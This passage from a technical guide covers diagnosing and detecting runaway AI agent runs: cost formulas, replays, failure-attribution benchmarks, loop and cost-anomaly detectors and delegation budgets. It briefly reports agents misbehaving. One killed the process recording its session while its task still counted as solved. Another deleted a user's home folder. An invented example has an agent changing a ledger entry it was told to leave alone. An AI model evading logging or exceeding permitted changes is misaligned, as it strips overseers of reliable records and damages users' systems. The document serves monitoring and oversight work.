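In the middle column, 100 extra turns at the typical cost per turn account for $2.73 of the $4.94 excess. The other $2.21 comes from turns that cost more than usual, so shorter tool results or a compaction would have saved a noticeable amount.

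A contract turn cost the same as a typical one because the empty searches added so little text that the saving on cache writes cancelled the cost of rereading a longer history. Nearly all of the excess therefore comes from the number of turns, and the remaining question is why the agent kept searching.

A run can also be expensive without extra turns. If a changing timestamp at the top of the instructions prevents caching, an ordinary 20-turn run costs $3.10, almost as much as the contract run. This is easy to recognise in the token counts, because cache reads are zero.

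### Adding the child agents

The earlier formula for input applies to each agent separately, so the input of the whole run is a sum over all the agents, including the parent:

total input = sum over agents i of [Nᵢ·sᵢ + aᵢ·Nᵢ(Nᵢ − 1)/2]

Nᵢ is the number of turns agent i takes, sᵢ is its opening context, and aᵢ is the number of tokens it adds per turn.

Suppose a parent and six children normally take 20 turns each, at about 55 cents per agent, so the run costs $3.82. If one child takes 120 turns instead, the total rises to $8.76. That is only 2.3 times the usual cost, although the one child cost ten times as much as any of the others.

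Pooling the turns hides this. The run looks only moderately long, with little wrong, because it went from 140 turns to 240 and the average cost per turn rose by about a third. The operator should compare each child separately with its counterpart in the typical run. A child with no counterpart counts in full toward the excess, since the excess may come from starting sixty children instead of six.

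### Finding the turn where the runs diverge

Two runs of the same task almost never contain the same words, so the comparison should use the tool calls and their results. Small differences in order, such as reading two files in reverse order, can usually be ignored if the runs match again afterwards. The important difference is the first one after which they no longer match.

Suppose the typical run handled the same contract a week earlier. Side by side, the two records might read as follows.

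| Turn | Typical run | Contract run |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | Finishes reading the contract, which gives 90 days | Same |
| 16 | Searches for amendments and finds one | Makes the same search and gets an empty list |
| 17 | Opens the amendment, which cuts the period to 60 days | Searches again with different wording |
| 18–19 | Checks the amendment's date and signatures | Keeps searching |
| 20 | Answers "60 days" | Keeps searching |
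| 120 | | Answers "90 days" |

The agents first act differently on turn 17, so the turn 16 result is the one to read. Both agents had sent the same search, but only one got the amendment back, so the difference began in the search tool, not in the model's choice of action. The answer that passed the automatic check was also wrong.

If both searches had returned the same thing, the difference would have to come from how the model responded, perhaps by chance or because the agents' earlier context differed. Comparing the versions of the model, instructions and tools first avoids a long search for a difference that existed before turn 1.

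### Checking the explanation by replay

The comparison suggests that the empty list set off the loop, but it involves only two runs, which may differ in other ways. The operator can test this by repeatedly replaying the run from the end of turn 16, with the files, data and history restored to that point. In half of the replays, the operator replaces the empty list with the amendment and changes nothing else.

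Each version has to run several times to separate the effect of the change from chance. Suppose all eight replays with the empty list are still searching after 40 more turns, and all eight with the amendment finish quickly. If the change had no effect, this result would occur about once in 12,870 tries. If only three of the eight replays with the empty list got stuck and all eight with the amendment still finished, the evidence would be much weaker, because chance alone would produce that result about one time in ten.

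At Opus 5.5 prices, a stuck replay of 40 turns costs about $1.13, so eight cost around $9, nearly three times as much as the original run. That is worth paying if the fault may affect thousands of runs, but hardly worth it for one odd run.

A useful third version has the tool return the error "search unavailable". If the agent then stops and reports the problem, a clearer tool response would prevent the loop even when the search breaks again. The operator should run all replays on a copy of the system or feed in the recorded results. Otherwise, an agent that sent an email in the original run will send it again.

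### How well people and models find the decisive step

Often there is no typical run to compare with, so someone has to find the mistake by reading the record. Research on failure attribution measures how well people or models can do this. They get the record of a failed run and have to name the decisive step, roughly the earliest error that led to the failure. A step is one entry in the record, usually a turn or part of one.

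*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) defined the task of identifying the agent and step that caused a failure, and tested three simple ways of giving a model the record. Newer methods analyse the record before identifying the cause. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) maps which steps used which earlier results, then traces suspicious steps back to their sources and forward to their effects. *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) picks out likely steps from summaries and checks whether each error was already in the instructions the agent had received. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested six general models on the Traverse benchmark.

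The table gives the best score on each benchmark for naming exactly the right step. TraceElephant is the benchmark built by Chen, Wang and colleagues.

| Benchmark | Failed runs tested | Average steps | Best score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Who&When Pro, text runs | 300 | 7.5 (full benchmark) | 80.3% |
| Who&When | 184 | 22 | 52.7% |
| Traverse, software tasks | 306 | 28 | 26.8% |
| Traverse, computer use | 541 | 33 | 32.3% |
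| TraceElephant | 220 | not reported | 33.3% |
| LongRCA Bench | 1,140 | 156 | 24.1% |

Scores are generally lower on longer runs, but length isn't the only difference between the benchmarks. The errors in Who&When Pro are artificial, the benchmarks define the decisive step differently, and the scores come from several methods and models. The TraceElephant figure also comes from a method that knew the correct answer to the task and could rerun the system, though rerunning added only three percentage points.

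Stronger models help somewhat on long runs. On a 200-run subset of LongRCA Bench, the best method scored 31.5 per cent with Kimi K3 and 30.0 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 17.0 per cent when it received the whole record at once. A random guess would be right less than 1 per cent of the time on a run of average length, so these models find useful evidence, but they can't replace a check by replay.

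A small specialised model may diagnose runs better than a large general one. Rahman and colleagues trained Scout, a model with 4 billion parameters, on labelled steps, and it located the first mistake in a run more accurately than the much larger general models they compared it with. When Scout chose among several attempts at each Terminal-Bench task, the success rate rose from 81.8 to 90.2 per cent.

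People often disagree about the decisive step too. In a comparison by Zhang and colleagues, pairs of annotators working independently chose exactly the same step 40.3 per cent of the time, and in 38.1 per cent of pairs their choices were more than 20 steps apart. But in *CUADebug* (2026), a study of agents that operate a computer through its screen, annotators chose the same step in 85.8 per cent of cases. The screenshots and recordings they worked from may have helped, but the tasks were also different.

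Benchmarks can overstate how much annotators agree if they drop the difficult cases. For *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), three people annotated each of 110 software runs, and the published benchmark keeps only the 86 on which at least two chose the same step. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) instead scores a ranked list of steps, which allows for more than one reasonable answer.

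### Testing the labels by experiment

Even when annotators agree, they may have picked the place where the failure became visible, not the place where it began. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, tested this by restarting a coding agent from many points in 47 failed runs and counting how often it went on to solve the task. They define

V(hₜ) = probability of success when the agent continues from the history after step t

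drop at step t = V(hₜ₋₁) − V(hₜ)

The decisive step is the one where the agent's chance of success drops most. Four models, including GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, read the same runs and marked the first mistake. They picked the decisive step in 7 of 188 answers. At 66 per cent of the steps they marked, the agent's chance of success did not fall. A human annotator did only slightly better. Shen and colleagues measured 10 of the steps the annotator marked and found no fall at 5 of them.

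In 81 per cent of the runs, the decisive step was an action that only read something, and it typically came a little over a quarter of the way through. The models were more likely to mark a later edit, where the wrong idea first appeared in the code.

In 30 of the 47 runs, though, the chance of success fell over many steps, with no single step causing most of the drop. In simulated repeats of the whole procedure, even this method found the same decisive step only 28 per cent of the time. All 47 runs also had a point of no return, after which the chance of success stayed below 15 per cent with high statistical confidence, and the method found this point more reliably.

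The study covers two small open models on one software benchmark, and each curve took an average of 331 restarts. An operator with one expensive run can't restart it that many times, but can use the same method at the one or two turns that stand out in a comparison with a typical run.

The scores in the table all come from failed runs. A run that succeeds at ten times the usual cost may contain no decisive error in the benchmarks' sense, and none of the benchmarks tests whether a reader can find the turn where it became expensive. Shen and colleagues' method could be adapted to such runs by measuring the average remaining cost instead of the chance of success. For loops, the annotation rule in *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) fits better than labelling a single step. If an agent keeps making the same unsuccessful query, the rule counts every attempt after the first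 as contributing to the failure.

### Choosing which runs to read

A post from the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF) describes a team that automatically reviews every finished session, because nobody can read hundreds of traces a day. The program checks each session's duration, cost, number of tool calls and signs of looping, and people read only the sessions it flags. These checks need no language model, so running them on every session costs little.

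AAIF would also send a run to a person if it changed something outside the run, retried repeatedly, or skipped a verification step. The reviewer first gets a short summary with the task, the tools used, the errors and the final output. A program should build this summary from the trace, not from the agent's own account. Before reading any text, the reviewer looks at the shape of the span tree. In the contract run, a column of 104 searches would stand out.

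Language models are less suitable for the first pass because they flag too many successful runs. In Shen and colleagues' study, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol each reported a mistake in 8 of 10 successful runs. At that rate, a company with 450 successful runs a day would have 360 false alarms to review. The ten runs came from tasks the agent often failed, so the rate may be lower on easier tasks.

Simple checks can miss many problems. A keyword search missed 77 per cent of the 65 unsafe actions that Rahman and colleagues found in their collection of runs. Reviewers can learn what the flags miss only by reading unflagged runs, so a few are worth reading each week. For most of a reviewer's time, though, AAIF's advice against reviewing runs at random makes sense.

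### Limits of a record

A trace may include the model's stated reasoning, but that text is also model output and may not give the cause of the action. In one run that Shen and colleagues examined closely, a file search on step 6 led the agent to the wrong part of the code, and its success rate fell from 9 in 32 restarts to 0 in 32. In the runs they examined this way, the newest judges tended to mark a step where the agent stated its wrong diagnosis in full, so someone who relies on the stated reasoning may start looking too late in the run. If the contract agent wrote that it was searching once more "to be thorough", an investigator could test that explanation by changing the search result and seeing whether the agent stopped.

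Replays are not always possible or reliable. Shen and colleagues could reconstruct only 70 of 94 runs, because the others printed values that changed each time. When the team repeated an estimate based on eight restarts, the two results were usually the same but sometimes differed by as much as 38 percentage points. A run can't be replayed once the provider withdraws the model, and a replay is misleading if the provider has changed the model without changing its name.

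Prompts, tool arguments and results can contain personal data, passwords or company secrets. AAIF recommends removing this information before the record leaves the operator's own systems. Doing so can also remove evidence needed for the diagnosis. If a program blanks out every search query, nobody can tell 104 identical searches from 104 different ones. A partial solution is to store a keyed hash of each query, which is a code computed from the text with a secret key. Identical queries then have identical codes, but near-repeats still can't be detected because changing one letter produces a completely different code.

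A record is weak evidence if the agent could have altered it. In one of the runs that Rahman and colleagues audited, the agent killed the process that was recording its session, and the task still counted as solved. Recording from outside the agent's reach is safer. Chen, Wang and colleagues captured every request with a program between the agents and the model, and the CNCF post recommends an audit log that only accepts additions. Neither method protects the record if the agent's permissions let it switch off the recorder or delete the log.

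A gap in the record doesn't prove tampering, since a recorder can also lose data when its server is unreachable. The provider's token counts offer an independent check. If the record contains 20 turns and the provider billed for 120 model calls, the record is missing 100 calls, and the operator should find out where they happened before trusting any explanation based on the 20.

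## Detecting a runaway run while it is still going

To catch a runaway run before it ends, a program has to check the record after every turn and raise an alarm based only on the turns so far. It can look for repetition, unusually high totals, or a lack of progress on the task. Each of these signals misses some runaway runs and also fires on some normal ones.

### Repetition

The simplest detector computes a hash of each tool call, a short code that is the same whenever the text is the same. If hₜ is the hash of the tool's name, arguments and result on turn t, the detector counts the matches in a window of the last w turns:

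repeats at turn t = number of turns i, from t − w + 1 to t, with hᵢ = hₜ

A repeat detector raises an alarm when the number of repeats reaches a limit. *DeLoop* (Chen et al.) counts even one exact repeat as a loop. That rule would have raised an alarm in 29 per cent of Qwen3-8B's runs with the full history, so detectors in practice usually wait for more repeats.

The detectors' limits vary. OpenHands, a coding agent, has an *agent stuck detector* that is on by default. OpenRouter, which gives developers access to many models, offers *doom loop detection* as an optional feature. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) describes a third detector, and *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) used a fourth to label finished runs.

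| Detector | What counts as a repeat | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | Same action, same result | 4 |
| OpenHands | Same action, ending in an error | 3 |
| OpenHands | Two actions alternating, with the same results | 6 cycles |
| OpenRouter | Same tool and inputs, on separate turns | Record at 2, block at 3, stop at 6 |
| *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* | Same tool and inputs, in a row | Remind at 5, stop at 8 if the calls keep failing |
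| *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* | Same tool and inputs, on consecutive turns | 3 |

Neither OpenHands nor OpenRouter gives test results to support its limits. How calls are counted matters as much as the limits themselves. OpenRouter counts five identical calls in one turn as a single call, because the model had not yet seen a result when it made them. Calls to other tools don't reset OpenRouter's count, but in the harness study any different call resets the count, so an agent that alternates between two failing commands never reaches the limit.

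All of these rules can mistake waiting for a loop. Four checks on a running build are enough to meet OpenHands's first condition. PraisonAI's *Loop Detection* has a separate detector for polling, but it looks for repeated identical results, which a healthy wait also produces. OpenRouter lets the developer exclude particular calls. Excluded calls still need some check, and elapsed time is a better one than the number of calls because the operator usually knows how long a build should take.

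Rewording causes the opposite error. In the contract run from earlier, the agent made 104 empty searches, nearly all worded differently, so their hashes differed. A looser test measures the overlap between two texts. The Jaccard similarity of two sets of words A and B is

J(A, B) = number of words in both / number of words in either

The evaluation study applied this measure to the agent's reasoning and classed the reasoning as stagnant when consecutive steps scored above 75 per cent. Suppose the contract agent searches for "supplier contract amendment notice period" and then "supplier contract amendment termination period". The two searches share four of their six distinct words and score 67 per cent, so a 75 per cent threshold would miss them. A lower threshold would catch them, but it would also flag useful variations.

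The detector can also compare situations instead of calls. *TIDE* (2026) defines a cycle as a stretch of actions that returns the environment to an earlier state. If the agent immediately goes round the same cycle again, the second pass counts as a loop, and

loop ratio = actions spent on repeated cycles / all actions

If two of ten actions repeat a two-action cycle that the agent has already completed once, the ratio is 20 per cent. Calculating the ratio requires a program that can detect when two states are the same, which is easy in a puzzle and harder when the agent works with a live website.

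### Unusual totals

A detector can also keep running totals of turns, tokens, money and child agents, and raise an alarm when any total goes far above normal. This works even if every call is different, so it can catch an agent that keeps widening its task. The detector needs totals for each child agent as well as for the whole run, because a runaway child can go unnoticed in the combined total if the other children are behaving normally.

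The average is a poor guide to what is normal. Suppose nine runs of a task used 0.45, 0.50, 0.52, 0.55, 0.58, 0.62, 0.66, 0.75 and 15.48 million input tokens, where the last is the 120-turn run from the first worked example. The usual score for an outlier is its distance from the mean in standard deviations:

z = (x − mean) / s, where s = √(sum of (xᵢ − mean)² / (n − 1))

Here the mean is 2.23 million and the standard deviation (s) is 4.97 million, so the last run scores 2.67. An alarm set at three standard deviations would not fire for this run or for any larger one, because the highest possible score among n values is (n − 1)/√n, which is 2.67 for nine. The score is limited because an extreme value raises the mean and especially the standard deviation. A score above 3 is possible only with eleven or more runs.

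The median and the median absolute deviation (MAD) avoid this problem:

MAD = median of |xᵢ − median|

robust score = 0.6745 × (x − median) / MAD

The factor 0.6745 puts the score on the same scale as standard deviations when the data follow a bell curve. The median of the nine runs is 0.58 million and the MAD is 0.08 million, so the last run scores 0.6745 × 14.90 / 0.08, or about 126.

Costs have a longer tail above the median than below it, so it is better to compute the score on their logarithms. The last run then scores about 17, which is still extreme. If more than half the runs have exactly the same value, as can happen with turn counts, the MAD is zero and can't be used for the score. A multiple of the median is then a simpler rule.

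Leaving the current run out of the calculation also helps, but only until the history contains a runaway run. If the nine runs above are the history, a new run would have to pass 17.1 million tokens to score 3, so a second run of 15.48 million would go unnoticed.

negiadventures' *Token Spend Anomaly Detection for Always-On AI Agents* (2026), a personal blog post, gives code that is only partly robust. It divides by the MAD but measures distance from a moving average, in which the newest run has a weight of 25 per cent. An alarm also requires a cost 1.8 times that average. Applied to the nine token totals in order, the average jumps to 4.33 million after the runaway run. The next run then sets off an alarm only above 7.8 million, 13 times the median. The post includes no tests of the method. Its advice to keep a separate baseline for each type of work is sound, because costs differ so much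 between tasks.

Even a good baseline may not separate failing runs from successful ones. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *TokenEconomizer*, examined 60 coding runs across six software projects. In the project Matplotlib, failed runs averaged 45 turns and successful ones 20, but in Sphinx the averages were 36 and 31. They therefore calculate a turn budget for each project:

budget = margin × a high percentile of the turn counts of earlier successful runs

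with a margin above 1. A run over budget gets a closer look but may continue.

### Amazon's starting thresholds

Amazon's cloud business publishes specific numbers in AWS's *AGENTCOST07-BP02 Establish proactive anomaly detection for agent cost patterns*. It suggests these starting points:

- token use at five times the session average, as a sign of a reasoning loop
- tool calls at three times their baseline rate
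- stored memory that doubles within an hour
- the cost of a workflow with several agents at twice its historical average

AWS also recommends collecting data for two to four weeks, then setting a warning at two standard deviations and a critical alert at three. It says the thresholds catch problems early enough to prevent material cost, but it cites no measurements for any of these figures and gives no detection or false-alarm rates.

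The table gives rough estimates of how often an ordinary run would set off each rule, based on the spreads measured in the earlier studies. The estimates assume that the logarithm of cost follows a bell curve and that the history is long and contains no runaway runs.

| Rule | Typical task | Highly variable task |
|---|---:|---:|
| 2 standard deviations above average | 1 in 25 | 1 in 23 |
| 3 standard deviations above average | 1 in 100 | 1 in 56 |
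| Twice the average | 1 in 170 | 1 in 12 |
| Five times the average | practically never | 1 in 365 |

On these figures, five times the average is a sensible limit for single runs, but twice the average is too tight for variable tasks. AWS intends the twofold limit for workflows with several agents, whose costs may vary less because each total combines several runs.

Basing the limit on average token use delays the alarm when the history includes a runaway run. With the eight normal runs as history, five times the average is 2.9 million tokens, and the 120-turn run passes that on turn 50, after spending $1.61. Adding one earlier runaway run to the history raises the limit to 11.2 million tokens, which delays the alarm until turn 102, after $4.30. Five times the median gives an alarm on turn 50 with either history.

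### Lack of progress

The most direct signal is a measure of the task itself, such as the number of tests that pass, the number of records processed or the number of relevant documents found. The detector keeps the best value so far and counts the turns since it last improved:

stall at turn t = t − last turn on which the best value improved

An alarm fires when a stall reaches a limit. *Same Model, Different Harness* (2026) describes a version for coding agents that uses fixed rules and needs no model call. The rules detect when an agent repeats a command and gets the same failure, or rereads the same material without making an edit.

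The contract run shows how much the choice of signal matters. The agent read its last new document on turn 15, then kept searching without success until turn 119. The median run takes 20 turns and costs 55 cents.

| Rule | Alarm on turn | Spent by then |
|---|---:|---:|
| Same search with the same result, four times | never | $3.26 |
| Four identical results in a row from one tool, whatever the query | 19 | $0.50 |
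| No new document for ten turns | 25 | $0.63 |
| Five times the median number of turns | 100 | $2.61 |
| Cost above $2.75, five times the median | 105 | $2.77 |

The two rules based on totals fire late because the run must first use five times the normal amount. The rule about identical results is the fastest, but it would also fire on an agent that rightly tries four searches before concluding that no amendment exists.

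A progress measure has to suit the stage of the work. *Continue or Restart?* (Srinivasan, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined a large collection of coding runs when each transcript reached 20,000 tokens. In the main dataset, only 33 per cent had made an edit by then. An alarm for "no edit yet" would have fired on two-thirds of the runs, including many that later succeeded. It would also miss an agent that restructures code nobody asked it to touch, because the agent keeps producing new edits without making progress on the task. A limit on total cost would eventually catch that run.

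### When most alarms are false

Runaway runs are rare, so even an accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms. Let p be the share of runs that are runaway, d the share of those that the detector catches (its recall), and f the share of normal runs that set off an alarm. The share of alarms that are real, called precision, is

precision = p·d / (p·d + (1 − p)·f)

Suppose 20 of 10,000 runs are runaway, and the detector catches 95 per cent of them with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. It catches 19 runaway runs and flags about 100 of the 9,980 normal ones. Only 19 of 119 alarms, or 16 per cent, are real. For half of the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to 0.19 per cent.

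Whether 16 per cent is good enough depends on how long each alarm takes to review and how much harm a runaway run can do. If a person spends five minutes on each alarm, 119 alarms take about ten hours. Stopping 19 runs like the 120-turn example would save at most $94, so the review would cost more than it saved. The ten hours would still be worth spending if each runaway run could delete a customer's files.

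The false-alarm rate has to apply to whole runs, not single checks. A detector that checks after every turn, with an independent 1 per cent chance of a false alarm each time, would flag 18 per cent of normal 20-turn runs (1 − 0.99²⁰).

A common remedy is to have a language model review each alarm. In Li and colleagues' system, a lightweight rule looks for repeated errors, dense error output or a run over its turn budget, and a model reads a short digest of recent actions only if the rule finds one of these. How much this helps depends on the model's accuracy. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (Dubey, 2026) tested one such judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which recognised 55 per cent of faults and wrongly flagged 5 per cent of healthy cases. If its errors were independent of the first detector's, it would reduce the 119 alarms to about 16, of which 10 would be real. Precision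 would rise to 67 per cent, but half of the 20 runaway runs would go undetected. Newer models may do better.

### Detectors tested on recorded runs

Several studies from 2026 test detectors on recorded runs, but they label runs as failed, faulty or stuck rather than unusually expensive. Their results apply only indirectly to runaway costs, because a run can fail at low cost or succeed at ten times the usual cost.

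Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026), in *CURA*, monitored an agent that operates a desktop computer. It attempted 361 tasks from the benchmark OSWorld and failed 71. At each step, the monitor combines six measurements into a score Sₜ. They include how much text the agent writes, whether the screen shows anything new, and how often its recent reasoning contains phrases such as "not working" or "going in circles". The monitor then keeps a running sum:

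Wₜ = max(0, Wₜ₋₁ + Sₜ − 0.5)

One odd step has little effect because the sum soon falls back towards zero, but a long series of odd steps pushes it over the alarm threshold. Kumar and colleagues set the threshold using successful runs only. They compared the monitor with two simpler alarms, one based on a running sum of tokens and the other on a step limit. The table gives the share of failures each method caught, with its false-alarm rate in brackets.

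| Highest false-alarm rate allowed | CURA | Tokens | Steps |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 5% | 24% (1.9%) | 27% (2.8%) | 18% (2.8%) |
| 10% | 41% (5.6%) | 34% (6.9%) | 34% (6.9%) |
| 20% | 56% (14.0%) | 38% (15.9%) | 47% (14.5%) |

At the middle setting, the step alarm fired at 40 steps and caught a third of the failures. CURA caught 41 per cent, or about five more runs out of 71. The comparison is slightly unfair to CURA, because it was tested on runs that weren't used to set its threshold, while the other methods were tested on runs that were used to set theirs.

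CURA raised its alarms early enough to be useful. When Kumar and colleagues replayed the runs at the middle setting, CURA flagged 30 of the 71 failures, a median of 31 steps before they ended. It also flagged 19 of the 290 successes, so 61 per cent of its alarms were correct. That precision depends on the failure rate, which was about one run in five. If only 20 runs in 10,000 were bad and the error rates stayed the same, just over 1 per cent of alarms would be correct.

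The monitor caught 61 per cent of failures in tasks that used several applications, where the agent tended to struggle for a long time, but only 22 per cent in browser tasks. It mostly missed runs that ended quickly with a confident wrong answer. Missing these runs is a serious weakness in a failure detector but matters less for controlling cost, because they are short.

Repetition alone had much lower precision in Li and colleagues' data. They reduced each failing output to its first error line and looked for the same line later in the run. Of the 60 runs, 45 repeated an error, including 9 of the 10 failures and 36 of the 50 successes. As an alarm for failure, this rule would have 90 per cent recall but only 20 per cent precision. More than half of the money spent after a first repeat went on runs that succeeded.

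Dubey trained monitors only on healthy runs and tested them on 2,823 recorded runs, mostly with small open models. Dubey had inserted most of the faults. The main monitor caught 48 to 100 per cent of loops, depending on the dataset, and in the example traces the alarm came one step after the fault began. However, on the few natural failures, the monitors ranked the runs no better than chance unless Dubey recalibrated them, so the results with inserted faults are probably too optimistic.

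*Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (2026) reports much higher figures for a small model trained to recognise when an agent is stuck, with 91.0 per cent precision and 92.0 per cent recall. GPT-5.2 produced the labels, so the figures measure agreement with that model, not with people or with what happened next. They imply that at least a quarter of the test steps were labelled "stuck", and precision would be much lower where stuck steps are rare.

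### When the model changes

A detector's baseline is specific to one model and one version of the agent. Suppose an upgrade raises the cost of every run by 45 per cent, in line with the JetBrains figure for newly released models. An alarm set at twice the old median would then fire at 1.38 times the new median. On a typical task, about 1 ordinary run in 7 would set it off, compared with 1 in 110 before the upgrade.

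Detectors based on behaviour have the same problem. When Dubey set a monitor's threshold on one small model and applied it to another doing similar tasks, the monitor raised false alarms on 75 per cent of healthy runs. After recalibration on the second model, the monitor separated healthy runs from bad ones well. When Kumar and colleagues gave their desktop agent a stronger planning model, the false-alarm rate tripled.

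An upgrade can also lower costs, leaving the old threshold too high, so runaway runs go undetected. AWS's guidance would imply waiting another two to four weeks for a new baseline, which is a long time to go without a reliable threshold. An operator can shorten the wait by running a fixed set of common tasks several times on the new version before switching over, which gives a provisional median for each task.

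### How early an alarm can come

An alarm in the first few turns would save the most money, but early signs of failure are weak. Researchers often measure a predictor by its AUROC, the probability that it gives a randomly chosen failed run a higher risk score than a randomly chosen successful one. Random guessing has an AUROC of 0.5.

In *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?*, Shi and Assunção (2026) found that predictors given part of a coding run scored about 0.62 on SWE-bench Verified, while a predictor based only on each problem's difficulty for other models scored 0.92. Once they accounted for the problem's difficulty and the model's ability, the run itself added practically nothing to the prediction.

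Srinivasan and colleagues tested this more directly, because their 147,002 runs included repeated attempts at the same task. They trained a small language model to predict failure from the first 20,000 tokens of the transcript. It scored 0.50, no better than guessing, at distinguishing successful from failed attempts at the same task. Its design came from *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* (2026), which reported token savings of 14.6 to 20.4 per cent. Both results can be true, because a monitor can save tokens by stopping attempts at hard tasks even if it can't tell which attempts at a given task will succeed.

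These studies predict failure from the start of a run, but a loop detector only has to recognise a loop that has already begun. The contract run was normal until turn 16, so no predictor could have flagged it at turn 10. A detector that kept checking could have raised an alarm by turn 19 or 25, when more than four-fifths of the cost was still to come.

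## Telling cost spikes, unsafe delegation and runaway actions apart

After an alarm, the operator still has to work out what kind of problem the run has. The right response may be to repair a loop, take away a password or warn a customer. Three questions separate the possibilities:

- **Cost spike.** How much did the run spend, compared with what the task normally costs?
- **Unsafe delegation.** Who received what authority and budget, and was it more than the task needed, or with too little supervision?
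- **Runaway action.** What did the run change outside itself, and did anyone ask for or permit the change?

Each question needs different evidence. A cost spike is visible only next to a typical cost, such as the median of earlier runs. An operator can judge delegation before the run starts, and it stays unsafe even if nothing goes wrong. Giving an agent full control of a laptop to correct a typo is unsafe even if the agent corrects the typo and stops. For actions, the operator compares what the run changed with what people allowed:

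runaway actions = changes made outside the run − changes that someone asked for or permitted

A change is outside the run if it would remain after the operator deleted the agent's record and temporary files. Overwriting a database entry, sending an email and renting a server all count. Slowing down a service that other people use also counts, even though it may leave nothing behind. The bill doesn't count, because otherwise every cost spike would also be a runaway action.

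A cost spike is a jump above usual spending, so a very large bill may not be one. Tom's Hardware reports that Peter Steinberger, who created the open-source agent OpenClaw and now works at OpenAI, posted a screenshot showing $1,305,088.81 of OpenAI usage in 30 days. The usage came from about 100 Codex agents run by a team of three, and OpenAI was paying for it. The team averaged about $43,500 a day, so a $20,000 day would be less than half its average, while $500 in a day would be a serious spike for most individual developers.

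### How the three combine

Each question has a yes or no answer that doesn't depend on the others, so there are eight combinations. Most of the examples below are invented, but the home-folder deletion has happened to real users.

| Cost spike | Unsafe delegation | Runaway action | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | An agent fixes a failing test in four turns |
| Yes | No | No | An agent that can only read documents makes 104 empty searches |
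| No | Yes | No | An agent with full control of a laptop corrects one typo and stops |
| No | No | Yes | An agent with access to the one ledger it has to correct also changes an entry it was told to leave alone |
| Yes | Yes | No | A parent starts 156 agents, each with its own full budget, to write a report from public sources |
| Yes | No | Yes | An agent with access to one test server is told to restart it once, gets stuck and restarts it 300 times |
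| No | Yes | Yes | An agent with full control of a computer deletes the user's home folder with one command |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | An agent with an unlimited cloud account rents dozens of servers that nobody asked for |

After a handful of reports that GPT-5.6 had deleted files, OpenAI found a common pattern, which OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux described in a statement quoted by Willison (2026). The model tried to change HOME, the setting that holds the location of the user's home folder, to point to a temporary folder, but mistakenly deleted the home folder instead. This happened mostly when users had given Codex full access to the computer and switched off its protections.

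Sottiaux gives no costs, but a deletion takes only one command, and a turn in the earlier worked example costs between 2 and 7 cents. A spending alarm would therefore not have detected it. Although Sottiaux calls the deletion "an honest mistake", it is still a runaway action, because the definition depends on what the agent changed, whatever the reason.

The opposite case appears in *GPT-5.6*, a post on OpenAI's community forum. A user of Codex on Windows reports about 25,000 calls and 76 restarts in one session on 29 July 2026. The session used up their whole allowance for the period and produced nothing. The user had run larger jobs earlier that month without trouble, and suspects the program was stuck in a cycle of restarting and compacting its history. The computer was almost unusable during the session, but the lasting loss was the allowance. This account is one person's reading of their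 own logs.

Agents seem to cause non-financial damage more often than financial damage. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 137 incidents in which an agent damaged a real system, lost money or acted in a user's name without authority. About half involved deleted data or code. Either 10 or 19 involved financial harm (7 or 14 per cent), as the report's chart and text disagree. Cyera sells data-security software, so it has a reason to look for lost data, and people may be less likely to publicise a surprising bill than a deleted database. Even so, an operator who monitors only spending would probably miss much of this damage.

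### How authority and money pass to child agents

Delegation starts when a person gives an agent a task, along with tools, credentials (such as passwords and keys) and perhaps a budget. The agent divides the task, writes instructions for each part and starts a child agent to carry them out. The program around the agents decides which tools, credentials and budget each child agent gets. If child agents can start their own agents, the same steps repeat one level down.

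A user can run several agents in parallel without writing any code. OpenAI offers a setting called "ultra" with GPT-5.6 that coordinates them.

If every agent starts b children, and this continues for d levels below the first agent, then

number of agents = 1 + b + b² + … + bᵈ = (bᵈ⁺¹ − 1)/(b − 1)

for any b above 1. The table applies this to agents that each take 20 turns, at the 55 cents per agent worked out earlier. The last column shows how much the run could spend if the user set a budget of $5 and every child received the same $5 again.

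| Children per agent | Levels | Agents | Share in the last level | Normal cost | Possible spending |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 3 | 2 | 13 | 69% | $7 | $65 |
| 3 | 3 | 40 | 68% | $22 | $200 |
| 5 | 3 | 156 | 80% | $85 | $780 |
| 10 | 3 | 1,111 | 90% | $607 | $5,555 |

Each agent in the table takes 20 turns and starts a modest number of child agents, so checking them individually would reveal nothing unusual. Most of the agents are in the last level, furthest from the person who set the task.

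The last column describes a real fault. Vaughan (2026), in a blog post about Khan's catalogue of overruns, summarises one group of entries as child agents that receive the parent's budget without any deduction. In the example, three children each spend the full amount. The remedy is to make the parent pay for what it hands out:

parent's own spending + budgets given to its children ≤ parent's budget

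If every agent follows this rule, the whole tree can't use more than the first agent received, however many levels it has. Keeping one budget for all the agents in a run has the same effect, as Vaughan's *Rollout Token Budgets and Multi-Agent Delegation* (2026) describes for Codex.

Forks are child agents that inherit their parent's history. In the forum post *Sub Agents are Fully Hydrating Parents Context*, a user compared 360 forks of a long conversation with 352 child agents that another person had started from a new session. The forks' usage was 2.6 times as high. The comparison was informal, but the size of the gap is plausible. In the worked example, a child that inherits about 46,000 tokens and resends them on each of its 20 turns processes 2.6 times as much input as one that starts fresh.

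Permissions need a similar rule. A child should receive no permission that its parent lacks, and of those the parent has, only the ones its part of the work requires:

child's permissions ⊆ parent's permissions ∩ permissions the subtask needs

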